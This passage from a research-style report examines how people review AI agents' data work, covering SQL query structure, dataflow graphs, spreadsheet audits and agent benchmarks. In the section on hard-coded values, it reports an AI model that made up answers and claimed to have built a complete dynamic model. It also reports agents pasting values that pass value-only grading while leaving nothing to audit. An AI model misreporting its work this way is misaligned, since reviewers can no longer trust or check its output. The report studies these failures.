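The account may also explain some of the results on pipelines and streams, because Jayvee's overview and Java's streams are declarative but keep the sequential information that the readers needed.

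### A test with business processes

Fahland's team predicted that the same pattern would hold for process models, diagrams of how an organisation does its work. In an imperative model, arrows lead from each activity to the next, as in a flowchart. A declarative model shows the activities and their constraints, such as "approval must come before payment" or "payment happens at most once", and allows any order that satisfies every constraint.

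Pichler, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*, tested the prediction by asking people to read models. They prepared four processes, each as an imperative model in the notation BPMN and as an equivalent declarative model in ConDec. Students of business process management at universities in Berlin and Innsbruck each worked on two models of each kind. For every model they answered four sequential questions, such as whether one activity must directly precede another, and four circumstantial ones, such as whether the process can end once certain activities have taken place. The researchers labelled the activities with random letters so that nobody could guess the answers from knowledge of the business. They analysed the answers of 27 students:

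| Type of question | Correct out of 4, imperative | Correct out of 4, declarative | Minutes, imperative | Minutes, declarative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.26 | 2.61 | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Circumstantial | 2.87 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2.79 |

The students did better with the imperative models on both kinds of question, including circumstantial questions, which should have suited the declarative models. Davulcu's team, reviewing this experiment, reports that the notation had a highly significant effect on both speed and accuracy (p < 0.001). The sizes of the gaps also give the match-mismatch account little support. The gap in accuracy was smaller for circumstantial questions, as the account would predict, but the gap in time was more than twice as large for them as for the other kind.

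Familiarity is one possible explanation, since people who study business processes have probably seen many flowcharts and few constraint diagrams. Pichler and colleagues gave the students a legend for each notation and a worked example, but these can't replace years of exposure. The random letters also prevented the students from relying on knowledge of the process, which reviewers usually have. Someone who knows how refunds work can use that knowledge to check the constraint "approval before payment", but not "X before R".

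Another explanation is that constraints interact. Suppose a model contains two rules: a payment must follow every approval, and exactly one payment takes place. Together they imply a third rule, that nobody may approve anything after the payment, because that approval would need a second payment. The diagram doesn't show this third rule, so readers have to derive it. Researchers call such an interaction a hidden dependency. In a small follow-up study, process analysts explained declarative models aloud. They handled most single constraints well but seldom mentioned the hidden dependencies. They also tended to describe each model as a sequence, starting with whatever seemed to come first, although the models prescribed no single sequence.

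SQL is only partly like these models. The reader of a ConDec model has to imagine the many courses of events it permits, while a query describes one result, and its reader can usually trace how each table feeds into the next. The process experiments are therefore better evidence about rules for an agent's behaviour, or plans it expresses as constraints, than about its queries.

Hidden dependencies do occur in SQL, though. The query for net sales uses `LEFT JOIN` to keep orders that have no refunds. Suppose an agent wants to leave out orders with large refunds, and adds one line before the final `GROUP BY`:

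```sql
WHERE r.refunded < 100
```

This changes the result from 220 for North and 300 for South to a single row with 120 for North, even though no order in the example has refunds of 100 or more. Orders 1 and 3 have an empty value for `refunded`, which doesn't pass the test, so the database drops both. `COALESCE` turns empty values into zeros, but it is in the `SELECT` part of the query, which takes effect after `WHERE`.

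The error is circumstantial because it concerns the conditions under which an order counts. To find it, the reader still needs to know the sequence in which the clauses are evaluated, which SQL text hides by putting `SELECT` first. *QueryVis* (2020), which proposes diagrams for SQL, mentions a related weakness, "poor syntactic locality", meaning that parts of a query can be far apart in the text even when they belong together.

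### What a reviewer asks

A reviewer of an agent's data work asks both kinds of question. To decide whether to accept the net sales figures, they mostly need to know whether the agent deducted all refunds or only those already paid, and what happened to orders without refunds. These are circumstantial questions, and the reviewer can find the answers more directly in a query's filter than in a loop that skips rows in several places.

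Other checks depend on the order of the steps. If the agent had joined the two tables before totalling the refunds, order 2 would have appeared twice, once for each refund, and North's total would have been 420. A reviewer who suspects this has to check whether the agent totalled the refunds before joining the tables. Order also matters when a figure looks wrong, because the reviewer has to follow the data step by step to find where it first goes wrong.

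When an agent acts on the world, the order of its actions may be the main thing to check. If an agent cleaned up a customer database, a reviewer might want to know whether it backed up the data before deleting any records. A declarative description of the finished database wouldn't show this.

A reviewer needs to see the conditions and the order in which intermediate results depend on one another, but not the arbitrary order in which a loop runs. A declarative artifact can show those dependencies if its author writes it in named steps.

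### What named steps add

With a WITH clause that names two steps, the query for net sales reads from top to bottom:

```sql
WITH refund_totals AS (
    SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
    FROM refunds
    GROUP BY order_id
),
net_orders AS (
    SELECT o.order_id, o.region,
           o.amount - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0) AS net
    FROM orders AS o
    LEFT JOIN refund_totals AS r
      ON r.order_id = o.order_id
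)
SELECT region, SUM(net) AS net_sales
FROM net_orders
GROUP BY region;
```

The first step totals the refunds for each order, the second calculates each order's net amount, and the last adds up those amounts by region. A reader can see that the totalling comes before the join without searching for matching parentheses. They can also examine one step at a time. If they replace the last three lines with `SELECT * FROM net_orders;`, where the asterisk means all columns, the database shows the net amounts of 100, 120 and 300.

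The same check would expose the faulty filter. If the agent had put `WHERE r.refunded < 100` into the second step, `net_orders` would contain one row where the reader expects three. Someone who didn't know how SQL treats empty values could still notice that two orders had disappeared.

Another way to show the order is to change SQL itself. In the pipe syntax of BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, a query can start with its source table. As *Query and Conquer* (2025) describes it, each operator then takes in a table and produces a new one. The search for orders with more than 50 in refunds becomes:

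```
FROM refunds
|> AGGREGATE SUM(amount) AS refunded GROUP BY order_id
|> WHERE refunded > 50
|> SELECT order_id;
```

A query in SQL pipe syntax lists operations in the order the data flows through them, much like a Java stream, but the engine can still choose how to execute them. A reader can cut the query off after any line to see the table at that point. But pipe syntax doesn't require a name for each intermediate table, as WITH clauses do, so the reader has to work out what each line achieves.

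A program can also add step-by-step order after a query is written. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) presents a system that splits a generated query into clauses, uses fixed rules to explain each one in English, and lists the explanations in the order the clauses take effect. If a step is wrong, the user corrects its explanation and the system rewrites that clause instead of the whole query. Explanations produced by fixed rules follow the query more closely than a summary that a language model writes freely.

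There is little evidence that any of this helps reviewers. *Intuitionistic Logic Programming for SQL* (2016) gives readability as one reason for breaking up complex queries, and *APEX-SQL* (2026), which describes an agent for querying databases, includes a tip to use WITH "for clarity" when a query has several dependent steps. Programmers often give this advice, and it may well be right, but these remarks are not measurements of how well people understand the result. *SPOC-SQL* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its system divides a query into sub-questions, and over 100 participants rated the resulting information almost as highly as a version written by people, and higher than an ordinary language model's version. But these were ratings on ten-point scales, and people's impressions of code have often not matched how well they understood it.

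Researchers could run a simple, direct test by planting the same error in nested queries and in queries with WITH clauses, then counting how many reviewers find it in each. They could also vary the number of steps, because a query with twenty named steps would make its reader jump back and forth between definitions, which students disliked in Jayvee. Until someone runs such a test, a sensible rule for agents is to name a step wherever it produces a figure that the reviewer could check independently, such as the net amount of 120 for order 2.

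## Are dataflow graphs easier to check than text?

Named steps make the dependencies in a query easier to find, but the reader still has to match each name with the places that use it. A dataflow graph shows those dependencies as arrows. In one experiment, students found errors faster and more accurately in a graph than in equivalent text. But graphs of conditions have often been harder to read than text. In a test of people on six real AI mistakes, a diagram clearly helped with only one.

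### What a graph shows and hides

Besides showing which inputs reach the result and where they meet, a graph can display the table at each stage, or at least its number of rows. Suppose the agent's calculation of net sales contains the faulty filter described earlier, which was meant to remove orders with large refunds but also drops orders with none:

```
refunds --> total per order --+
2 rows      1 row             |
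                              v
orders ------------------> attach --> refund below 100 --> total per region
3 rows                     3 rows     1 row                1 row
```

The drop from three rows to one gives the reader a reason to open the filter. Row counts would also expose the mistake of joining the tables before totalling the refunds, because that join would turn three orders into four rows.

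The label "refund below 100" doesn't show what happens to empty values. A missing step is harder to notice because it has no node. If the manager wanted to deduct only refunds already paid out, a graph without that filter would look complete and have normal-looking row counts. Text can hide a missing step too, but readers may be more likely to forget this risk when they see a tidy diagram.

### Following the data

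The cleanest comparison of graphs and text is in *Advantages of a Visual Representation for Computer Programming* (Whitley, Novick and Fisher, 2001). The researchers taught 31 computer science students part of LabVIEW, a language for laboratory software in which programs look like circuit diagrams. Fifteen students then read LabVIEW diagrams, and the other 16 read an equivalent text version of the same dataflow language. This design avoids the main problem with the Jayvee experiment, where the two languages differed in several ways at once.

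In three debugging problems, students received a written specification and had to find the one error in the code. The diagram group was more accurate and faster. It also did better at saying in which order pairs of operations could run. The groups were about equally accurate at working out output values from given inputs, but the diagram group took longer.

Arvan and colleagues found that predicting output was the most reliable task, but an experiment that used only that task would not have shown the diagram's advantage in finding errors. The debugging problems are closer to what a reviewer does.

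A larger experiment had weaker results. *Debugging Data-Flows in Reactive Programs* (Banken, 2017) describes RxFiddle, a debugging tool that draws a graph of how streams of events feed into one another in a reactive program. For any path through the graph, it also shows the values that passed each point over time. Some participants used RxFiddle and the others used a web browser's ordinary debugger. Of the 111 who began, 58 reached the last of four tasks.

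The RxFiddle group was significantly faster on the third task, which was to find the event that led to a bug. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three tasks, including the last, which was to identify a bug and propose a fix. Only 25 people solved the last task, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The third task suited RxFiddle, which lets people trace a value backwards, and the timeline of values may have helped more than the arrows.

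### Conditions are harder to draw

Green and Petre's *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* tested how easily people read conditionals, the parts of a program that determine what happens in which case. LabVIEW can draw these as nested structures or with symbols for "and", "or" and "not", but people found the text versions easier to read. Unfamiliarity with circuit diagrams probably doesn't explain the result, because Green and Petre also tested electronics designers who knew such diagrams well, according to course slides by Arab (2017). Their explanation was that the structure of the graphics is harder to scan than the structure of text.

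Programmers may simply have more practice with text. *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (1997) reports a replication of an earlier experiment that favoured text, and suggests that graphics may suit technical people who don't program better than they suit programmers. But graphs also did worse in a recent experiment with non-professionals. In *Block-based or graph-based?* (2025), Ritschel, Holmes and colleagues had 113 people program a mobile robot, including the conditions for when it should act. One group built these conditions from blocks that fit together like jigsaw pieces, and the other drew them as dataflow graphs. On average, the block group did better at writing programs and at understanding conditions others had written. Yet when the researchers showed people both designs, each group slightly preferred the one with graphs.

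These results make sense if arrows work well for showing data moving between operations but poorly for showing logic. A graph needs several shapes and lines to express the condition "region is North and amount is over 100", which fits in half a line of text.

Two experiments favored diagrams over text, but the text in both was hard to read. *QueryVis* draws the logic of an SQL query. Boxes represent tables, lines connect columns that the query compares, and a dashed border means "there is no such row". One example query finds people whose exact set of liked beers nobody else shares. SQL needs several nested "not exists" clauses for this, while the diagram can replace a double negative with "for all".

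Leventidis and colleagues, who developed QueryVis, recruited 42 people online who had passed a short SQL test. After a tutorial of two or three minutes, each person read nine queries, some as SQL, some as diagrams and some as both, and chose the right meaning from four similar descriptions:

| Compared with SQL alone | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram alone | 20% less (p < 0.001) | 21% fewer (p = 0.15) |
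| Diagram and SQL together | 1% less (p = 0.30) | 17% fewer (p = 0.16) |

The evidence on errors is weak. The researchers had wanted 84 participants, and they excluded another 38 people for rushing or cheating. A reviewer who checks both the SQL and the diagram probably wouldn't save any time. QueryVis also leaves out how a query handles empty values, on the grounds that this doesn't affect the query's intent. In the net sales example, how the query handles empty values determines whether two of the three orders count.

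The other experiment used the constraint diagrams that Pichler and colleagues compared with flowcharts. Haisjackl and Zugal (2015), in *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models*, gave nine students one process as a diagram and another as text. The students answered 79% of questions correctly with the diagrams and 74% with the text. They were also faster with the diagrams, averaging 28 minutes instead of 37 on the first process and 15 instead of 24 on the second. But on the first process, the text readers were more accurate (82% against 77%). The text consisted of three separate lists, for activities, constraints and the links between them, so readers had to keep looking things up. Better-organised text might have closed the gap.

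### Diagrams of an AI's analysis

In *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested a diagram on mistakes that a language model had made. While the model writes Python code to analyse a dataset, WaitGPT picks out operations such as filtering, sorting and merging, and adds each to a diagram as it runs. Small pictures of tables move along the arrows and shrink when rows disappear. The user can click a node to see the data, edit a setting or ask the model about that step.

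Twelve postgraduate students judged whether the code for ten tasks was free of errors. They had the diagram for half of the tasks, with the code available if they wanted it, and commented code without a diagram for the other half. Six people therefore judged each task in each condition. The code was wrong in six tasks:

| The model's mistake | Caught with diagram | Caught with code only |
|---|---|---|
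| Sorted values as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Left duplicates in (first dataset) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left duplicates in (second dataset) | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

In total, people caught 24 of 36 mistakes with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it. The whole difference came from the sorting mistake, since people caught 19 of 30 on the other five tasks in both conditions. Xie and colleagues think people did well on the sorting task because they could easily open the data table. Sorting numbers as text puts 1000 before 200, which is easy to notice in a table but hard in code.

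The missing filter is an example of an error that a diagram hides. The task was to list the ten current employees with the highest salaries, but the model did not exclude people on leave. Nothing in the diagram showed where that filter should have been.

The experiment had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit. Ten of the 12 said the diagram made them more confident that the results were correct, but participants caught few additional mistakes, so some of that confidence was probably misplaced.

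A test with AI-written SQL also found little benefit. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which people corrected the queries. Some edited the SQL directly, while others used a graph, a step-by-step view or a chat. The researchers found no significant overall difference in accuracy or time.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *From Review to Reuse*, a study of agents that work across several files and applications. They built Trace2Flow, which turns the record of a finished run into a graph that users can inspect, edit and run again. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs in which either the prompt or the agent had introduced an error. They understood the runs better and detected errors better with the graph than in a prompt-only condition. Some errors were impossible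 to identify from the final output.

People mainly succeeded when they compared several sources of evidence, so the graph was most useful alongside the other records. The experiment is good evidence that showing people the process helps. It didn't test whether a graph works better than a readable script, because the alternative was a prompt-only interface.

### Graphs that run and graphs drawn afterwards

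WaitGPT draws its graph from a script, and Trace2Flow draws one from the record of a run. In other systems, the graph is the program. In *Flowco* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2025), users draw the steps of an analysis and a language model writes the code for each node. Users can read a node as a short description, a list of requirements or code. Twelve students preferred Flowco to ChatGPT for similar tasks, but the experiment didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

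An agent can also build the graph itself. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) presents an agent that adds and removes operations on a canvas, runs the graph after each change and keeps every version. On 104 data science tasks, it was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for an agent that wrote scripts with the same model, and it cost about 13% less per task. Using a graph can therefore help an agent do its work, but the researchers did not test how well people could check that work.

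If the agent's program is itself a dataflow graph, the arrows are reliable evidence of where the data went. For example, if no arrow leads from a refunds table to the result, the agent didn't use that table, unless code inside a node fetched it separately. A graph drawn from a script can be wrong or incomplete even if the script is right, because another program has to translate the script into the graph. WaitGPT, which draws graphs this way, recognises common operations from three Python libraries but displays a custom function only as "lambda function", without its contents.

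Wu and colleagues chose to draw the graph afterwards because this leaves the agent free to work as it likes, whereas an agent that must build a graph may have to limit itself to operations that the workflow system supports. A graph drawn afterwards can still help a reader trace a claim to its origin. In an example from *LEDGER* (2026), a reviewer of an air-quality analysis can follow a reported finding back through a plot and several tables to the source data.

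Even when a system runs the graph itself, the graph's nodes can still be opaque. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes common frameworks in which a fixed graph determines which agent acts next and where a person must approve an action. A reviewer can extract that structure from the source code before anything runs. But many of the nodes are AI agents, which may respond differently to the same input.

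In an example from Bai and colleagues, a dataflow graph helps an analyst find a questionable choice inside a node, but she still has to judge that choice herself. She asks for the average film rating in each genre. After the agent joins the films with their ratings, about 20% of the rows have no rating, and the agent adds a Python function that drops them. The analyst finds this by checking the statistics at the join and following the arrows from there. She then tells the agent to count missing ratings as zero, and the averages fall by 0.6. That is arguably worse than dropping the rows, since a missing rating doesn't mean that viewers disliked the film.

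### How large can a graph get?

None of these experiments varied the size of the graph to find out where its advantage fades. WaitGPT's diagrams had five to 16 nodes and represented scripts of five to 47 lines. Three participants said the diagram helped more when the code was long, because the diagram still fitted on one screen. The process diagrams in Haisjackl and Zugal's experiment had 12 to 24 activities.

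Evidence about larger graphs comes mostly from people who built or analysed tools that use them. Banken tried RxFiddle on its own code and on an existing web application, and the graphs became too large to draw in a reasonable time. He expected understanding them could be an even bigger problem. Ritschel and colleagues note that large graphs are hard to lay out without long or crossing lines. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a website that summarises software research, describes a later analysis by Green and Petre, who found that visual programs can easily become incomprehensible as they grow and place "severe demands on working memory". They also found that adding code to these programs was very slow, which matters less if an agent makes the changes.

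An agent could easily produce an analysis with more than 24 operations. The usual remedy is to collapse related nodes into one, and Green and Petre found that visual languages make this easy. But a collapsed group can hide a bad filter. If the group displays its row counts, such as three orders in and one out, the reader at least has a reason to open it.

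## Do formulas that anyone can inspect get inspected? The record of spreadsheets

Row counts and diagrams can point to a suspicious step, but the reviewer still has to open it. Spreadsheets are a long-running test of whether people do, because anyone with the file can select a cell and read its formula. Few spreadsheets get a thorough check, and people who do look for errors often miss about half of them.

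### Errors in working spreadsheets

Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, estimated that 86% of spreadsheets contain errors. *Auditing spreadsheets* (Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) cites this figure alongside later audits by Powell, Baker and Lawson, who found errors in 14 of 25 working spreadsheets. The people who had built the spreadsheets confirmed 117 errors. Of these, 47 did not affect the results, but the largest of the other 70 had an impact of US$100 million.

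These shares can be high even if people are careful. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that people get 95–98% of cell entries right. Suppose that 2% of formulas are wrong and that errors occur independently. The chance that a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has no errors is then 0.98^100, or 13%, so 87% of such spreadsheets contain at least one. If a checker finds and fixes 60% of the errors, 0.8% of formulas are still wrong, and 55% of the spreadsheets contain an error. These estimates are rough because errors are not fully independent, since people copy formulas and repeat the same mistake.

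Programmers make errors at a similar rate, in about 2–5% of lines. But software companies spend 30–40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, which reduces the rate to 0.1–0.2% before they ship a product. In working spreadsheets, the error rate is almost as high as when the spreadsheets were first finished. Aurigemma and Panko infer that little effective checking happens in between, and this is supported by surveys showing that quick checks are common and extensive testing is rare.

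One reason formulas go uninspected is the time it takes. In Panko's experience, a commercial inspection takes three to five people about 50 hours each. Testing is also difficult because the tester needs to know the right answer, which for a complex spreadsheet may require building a second one. Spreadsheet errors also usually give no warning, whereas a faulty program often crashes.

### How much do people find when they look?

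In an experiment that Aurigemma and Panko describe, Anderson (2004) asked 65 people to inspect a spreadsheet with 15 seeded errors, meaning errors planted by the experimenter. On average, they had used spreadsheets for almost seven years. Anderson also ran 11 auditing tools, programs that flag suspicious cells, on the same spreadsheet. People found 37% of the errors and the tools 27%, but the averages conceal large differences:

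| Seeded error | Found by people | Found by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Range leaves out some cells | 52% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| Operations happen in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |

The sales example shows why people miss numbers stored as text. If the refund of 30 were text, `SUMIFS` would skip it, and net sales for North would be 250 instead of 220. The refund cell would still display 30 and both formulas would be correct, so a reviewer could read every formula and find nothing wrong. A tool can test the type of every cell, but it can't detect that a formula leaves out a variable without some information about what the formula should calculate.

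Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones, because experimenters tend to plant mistakes that are simple to define. Anderson, for example, planted few errors that came from misunderstanding the business or leaving out a required step. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used spreadsheets in which business students had made their own mistakes while forecasting a company's income. According to Schalkwijk and colleagues, human inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors, and two auditing tools flagged five, even though the people scoring the tools knew where the errors were and gave the tools the benefit of the doubt.

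An agent's reviewer will often do worse than these inspectors, who had one small spreadsheet and were told to look for errors. Someone who opens a workbook to get a sales figure, for example, has neither advantage.

### Why formulas are easy to overlook

A cell shows only its value, so a reader has to select it to tell whether a 220 was typed or calculated. Doing this for hundreds of figures is tedious. Unclear spreadsheets can have serious consequences. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that when Barclays was buying assets of the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led it to buy 179 more than it intended.

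Most of the reading is unnecessary, because people usually copy one formula down a whole column. In *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026), an example table multiplies a price by a quantity in each of 909 rows. The formulas look different in ordinary notation (`=C2*D2`, `=C3*D3` and so on), but in R1C1 notation, which gives positions relative to the current cell, they are all `=RC[-1]*RC[-2]`. A reviewer could check that one formula and then look for rows that differ from it. Cheng summarizes formulas this way to help language models read spreadsheets, but people could use the summaries too.

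Auditing tools offer similar overviews. Schalkwijk and colleagues showed eight auditors one called PerfectXL, which came out of Hermans's research and company. Most liked its diagrams of how sheets and formulas fit together, but they had more doubts about its risk ratings. One auditor said that if a sheet is green, "then it will be correct". That conclusion is dangerous because other tools had missed 92 of 97 real errors.

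### Spreadsheets built by agents

People made all of these errors, and they had at least written the formulas themselves. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that AI may prevent some typing slips but can also repeat one wrong formula consistently. It also warns that people who let AI write their spreadsheets may never understand them.

The large AI companies now offer agents for spreadsheets. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Excel add-in as able to explain formulas with references to cells, debug errors, and change assumptions while preserving dependent formulas. OpenAI's add-in lets users build, edit and explain spreadsheets in ordinary language. Microsoft's Excel Copilot carries out complex tasks by itself, according to *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a study by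 Microsoft researchers. Cheng lists Google's Gemini in Sheets among tools that perform or suggest actions on request.

Benchmarks show that these agents still need checking. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks in workbooks averaging about 12 sheets. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 35% overall. In financial modelling, it got about 90% of the required cell changes right, but only 34% of its workbooks were entirely correct. It did worst at debugging, succeeding in only 12% of tasks when it had to find and repair errors without being told where they were. It often failed because it hadn't inspected enough of the workbook. On 30 difficult tasks, the best of four commercial products, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%.

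Newer models have replaced the ones in that test, but agents still fail many spreadsheet tasks. In *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Uniyal, Singh and colleagues found that the best agent completed 33.7% of tasks based on real workbooks when the request was brief. Agents did best on formulas and could do almost none of the pivot tables, which summarise data by category.

In October, Poeltl and colleagues tested agents on building 101 financial workbooks from scratch, the longest of which would take an experienced person about 33 hours. A workbook passed if it had the right answers and met most of a long list of standards for clarity and ease of maintenance. The best agent's workbooks passed 16% of the time. Many of the numerical errors came from misreading the instructions, such as paying a full monthly salary twice a month.

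### When there is no formula to inspect

An agent can also calculate a figure elsewhere, usually in Python, and paste the result into the workbook. In the sales example, H2 would contain the number 220 instead of a `SUMIFS` formula. The manager would see the same table, but selecting the cell would show only 220, with no formula to inspect, and the figure wouldn't change if someone corrected a refund.

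Such pasted figures are called hard-coded values, and they are common in agents' work. Yen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in software they had built and found that it hard-coded 24.7% of the cells in its answer sheets. They give no percentage for the commercial add-ins, but report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tend to hard-code values, especially on harder tasks. In an extreme case, Claude's add-in hard-coded an entire financial model. The revenue cell should have multiplied the number of orders by the price, but it contained only the result.

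The pasted values were usually correct, so a test that checks only the values wouldn't detect the problem. In one case, the web version of Claude filled the output columns of a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows of correct numbers and no formulas. An AI judge that also examined how the workbook was built failed the workbook because it was impossible to audit. Poeltl and colleagues point out that *SpreadsheetBench 2* mostly grades computed values, so an agent could do well on it and still leave little to inspect.

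Cheng, whose company sells an AI agent for Excel, suggests that one cause is training data. Language models have learned from huge amounts of freely available program code but from far fewer formulas, which are enclosed in spreadsheet files. The software around the model matters too. In the experiments by Yen and colleagues, Claude's web version relied on a program that couldn't handle circular calculations, which Excel supports. In one task, this produced 1,044 error messages, and the agent then tried to do the calculation in Python.

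Developers can instruct agents to avoid hard-coding. A set of instructions in *Skill Transfer* (2026) includes an example, labelled as bad, of a script that computes an average in Python and writes 42.5 into a cell. The agent should write a formula unless the user asks for fixed values. An organisation can also check for hard-coding automatically. A program can easily list the cells in a results table that contain typed numbers, which is much simpler than deciding whether a formula is right.

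People can also learn from a lack of formulas. Grok 4.20 was asked for a model whose reference solution had 20,925 formulas. It added none, made up the answers and reported that it had built a complete dynamic model. Someone who read only Grok's report could have believed it, but anyone who selected a few cells would have seen that there was no model.

### Breaking a formula into steps

Formulas can be too long to check. Yen and colleagues report that Claude's add-in often wrote "mega-formulas", which usually worked but were hard to interpret. Some of the long formulas from Claude's web version produced nonsensical values.

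In *Co-audit* (2023), Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed a general name for tools that help with this problem. They describe working with AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, receives a response and audits it by checking whether it matches what they intended. The user may accept the response, find a mistake in it, or realise that they asked for the wrong thing. Co-audit is any such check done with the help of a tool, whether or not the tool uses AI. The check doesn't have to prove that the response is correct.

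ColDeco, a co-audit tool for spreadsheets by Ferdowsi and colleagues (2023), splits an AI-written formula into helper columns that show its intermediate results. In the sales example, a helper column could show each order's refunds separately:

| Order | Amount | Refunds (helper column) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

If the refund of 30 were stored as text, the helper column would show 50 for order 2. A reader who knew about both refunds could see the mistake without understanding `SUMIFS`. Helper columns break a formula into steps, as `WITH` clauses do for a query, and they suit spreadsheets well because they put the intermediate results where people already look. But like dataflow graphs, they can't show that a condition is missing.

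### Does the reviewer have to take part?

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, a paper by the developers of the PISTA agent, goes further than Gordon and colleagues. It argues that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work are not enough.

PISTA works inside Excel. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains what it did and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees it once. The user can ask questions, correct the step, or try an alternative in a separate branch without losing the original.

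Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one task with PISTA and another with a basic version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five parts and was meant to take up to 15 minutes.

| Average per session | PISTA | Basic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed correctly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

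Only the difference in explanations is reported with a significance test (p = 0.015). That difference suggests that people understood more of what the agent had done. The difference in issues found was about six across all 16 sessions, and the count includes issues that the tool detected itself. With or without PISTA, people completed only about half of the task correctly.

These results don't show that people must take part during the work. PISTA users saw the steps earlier than users of the basic agent, but they also saw explanations and formulas that the basic agent didn't display. To find out whether timing matters, the researchers would have to show a third group the same explanations and formulas after the agent had finished. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of displaying formulas, because only six of the 16 participants used that feature.

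Participants reported noticing problems they would otherwise have missed, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. But one said trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. That could let errors through if an agent is often wrong.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether it helps to involve people before the work starts. Their agent asks questions, then proposes a plan of up to seven short steps, which the user can edit and carry out in stages. In an experiment with 24 people, participants preferred this agent to one that started immediately, and they needed to make fewer corrections afterwards. But the two agents' finished workbooks were not notably different. The plans deliberately left out technical details, so people could not use them to catch a wrong formula. Microsoft has since added a plan mode to Excel Copilot.

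Taking part also helps only the person who is present while the agent works. Yen and colleagues note that a financial model usually passes from an analyst to managers and then to the client, all of whom may question its assumptions. The managers and the client did not see the agent's pauses. If the analyst told the agent to deduct unpaid refunds, they can find out only if the workbook shows it, for example in a labelled column or a condition in a formula.

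## Do people catch an AI's mistakes when they can read its query?

Even if the manager and the client can see every condition in the agent's calculation, one of them still has to notice when a condition is wrong. In experiments with AI-written SQL, people who could read the query submitted many wrong answers, and researchers have not yet measured how much seeing the query helped. Reading the query alone also won't reveal some mistakes, because they depend on the data.

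### The same mistake in five forms

Suppose the agent makes the mistake mentioned earlier and joins the refunds to the orders before totalling them. Three orders then become four rows:

| Order | Region | Amount | Refund | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 100 | none | 100 |
| 2 | North | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | North | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| 3 | South | 300 | none | 300 |

The 200 from order 2 now counts twice, so net sales for North come to 420 instead of 220, while South is still right.

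If the agent gives only the answer, the reader sees "North 420, South 300". Someone who remembers that North sold 300 before refunds will know that 420 is impossible. In a real company the error would usually be harder to spot, because a few orders with two refunds would barely change a total across thousands of orders.

The faulty SQL looks like this:

```sql
SELECT o.region,
       SUM(o.amount - COALESCE(r.amount, 0)) AS net_sales
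FROM orders AS o
LEFT JOIN refunds AS r
  ON r.order_id = o.order_id
GROUP BY o.region;
```

This query is shorter than the correct one and easier to read. To find the mistake, a reader has to know that a join repeats an order for every matching refund and that an order can have more than one refund. The second fact is in the data, so even a SQL expert could miss the mistake.

A Pandas script can contain the same mistake:

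```python
joined = orders.merge(refunds, on="order_id", how="left")
joined["net"] = joined["amount"] - joined["refund"].fillna(0)
print(joined.groupby("region")["net"].sum())
```

Here `merge` joins the tables, `fillna(0)` replaces empty refunds with zero, and `groupby` totals the net amounts by region. The mistake is about as hard to see as it is in the query. It is less likely in a script that loops over the orders and the refunds separately, because that script adds each order only once.

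A spreadsheet with one row per order also avoids the double counting, because its `SUMIFS` formula adds up both refunds before subtracting them. But if an agent instead used a lookup function that returns only the first match, order 2 would show a net amount of 150 instead of 120, and North's total would be 250. A reader who knew about both refunds could see that the 150 was wrong.

A dataflow graph with row counts gives the clearest warning:

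```
refunds (2 rows) --+
                   |
                   v
orders (3 rows) --> join (4 rows) --> amount minus refund --> total per region
```

Even a reader who knows no SQL can see from the extra row that something is wrong at the join. Someone with only the query or the script would have to run it one step at a time to see that row.

### Faster answers, but not more correct ones

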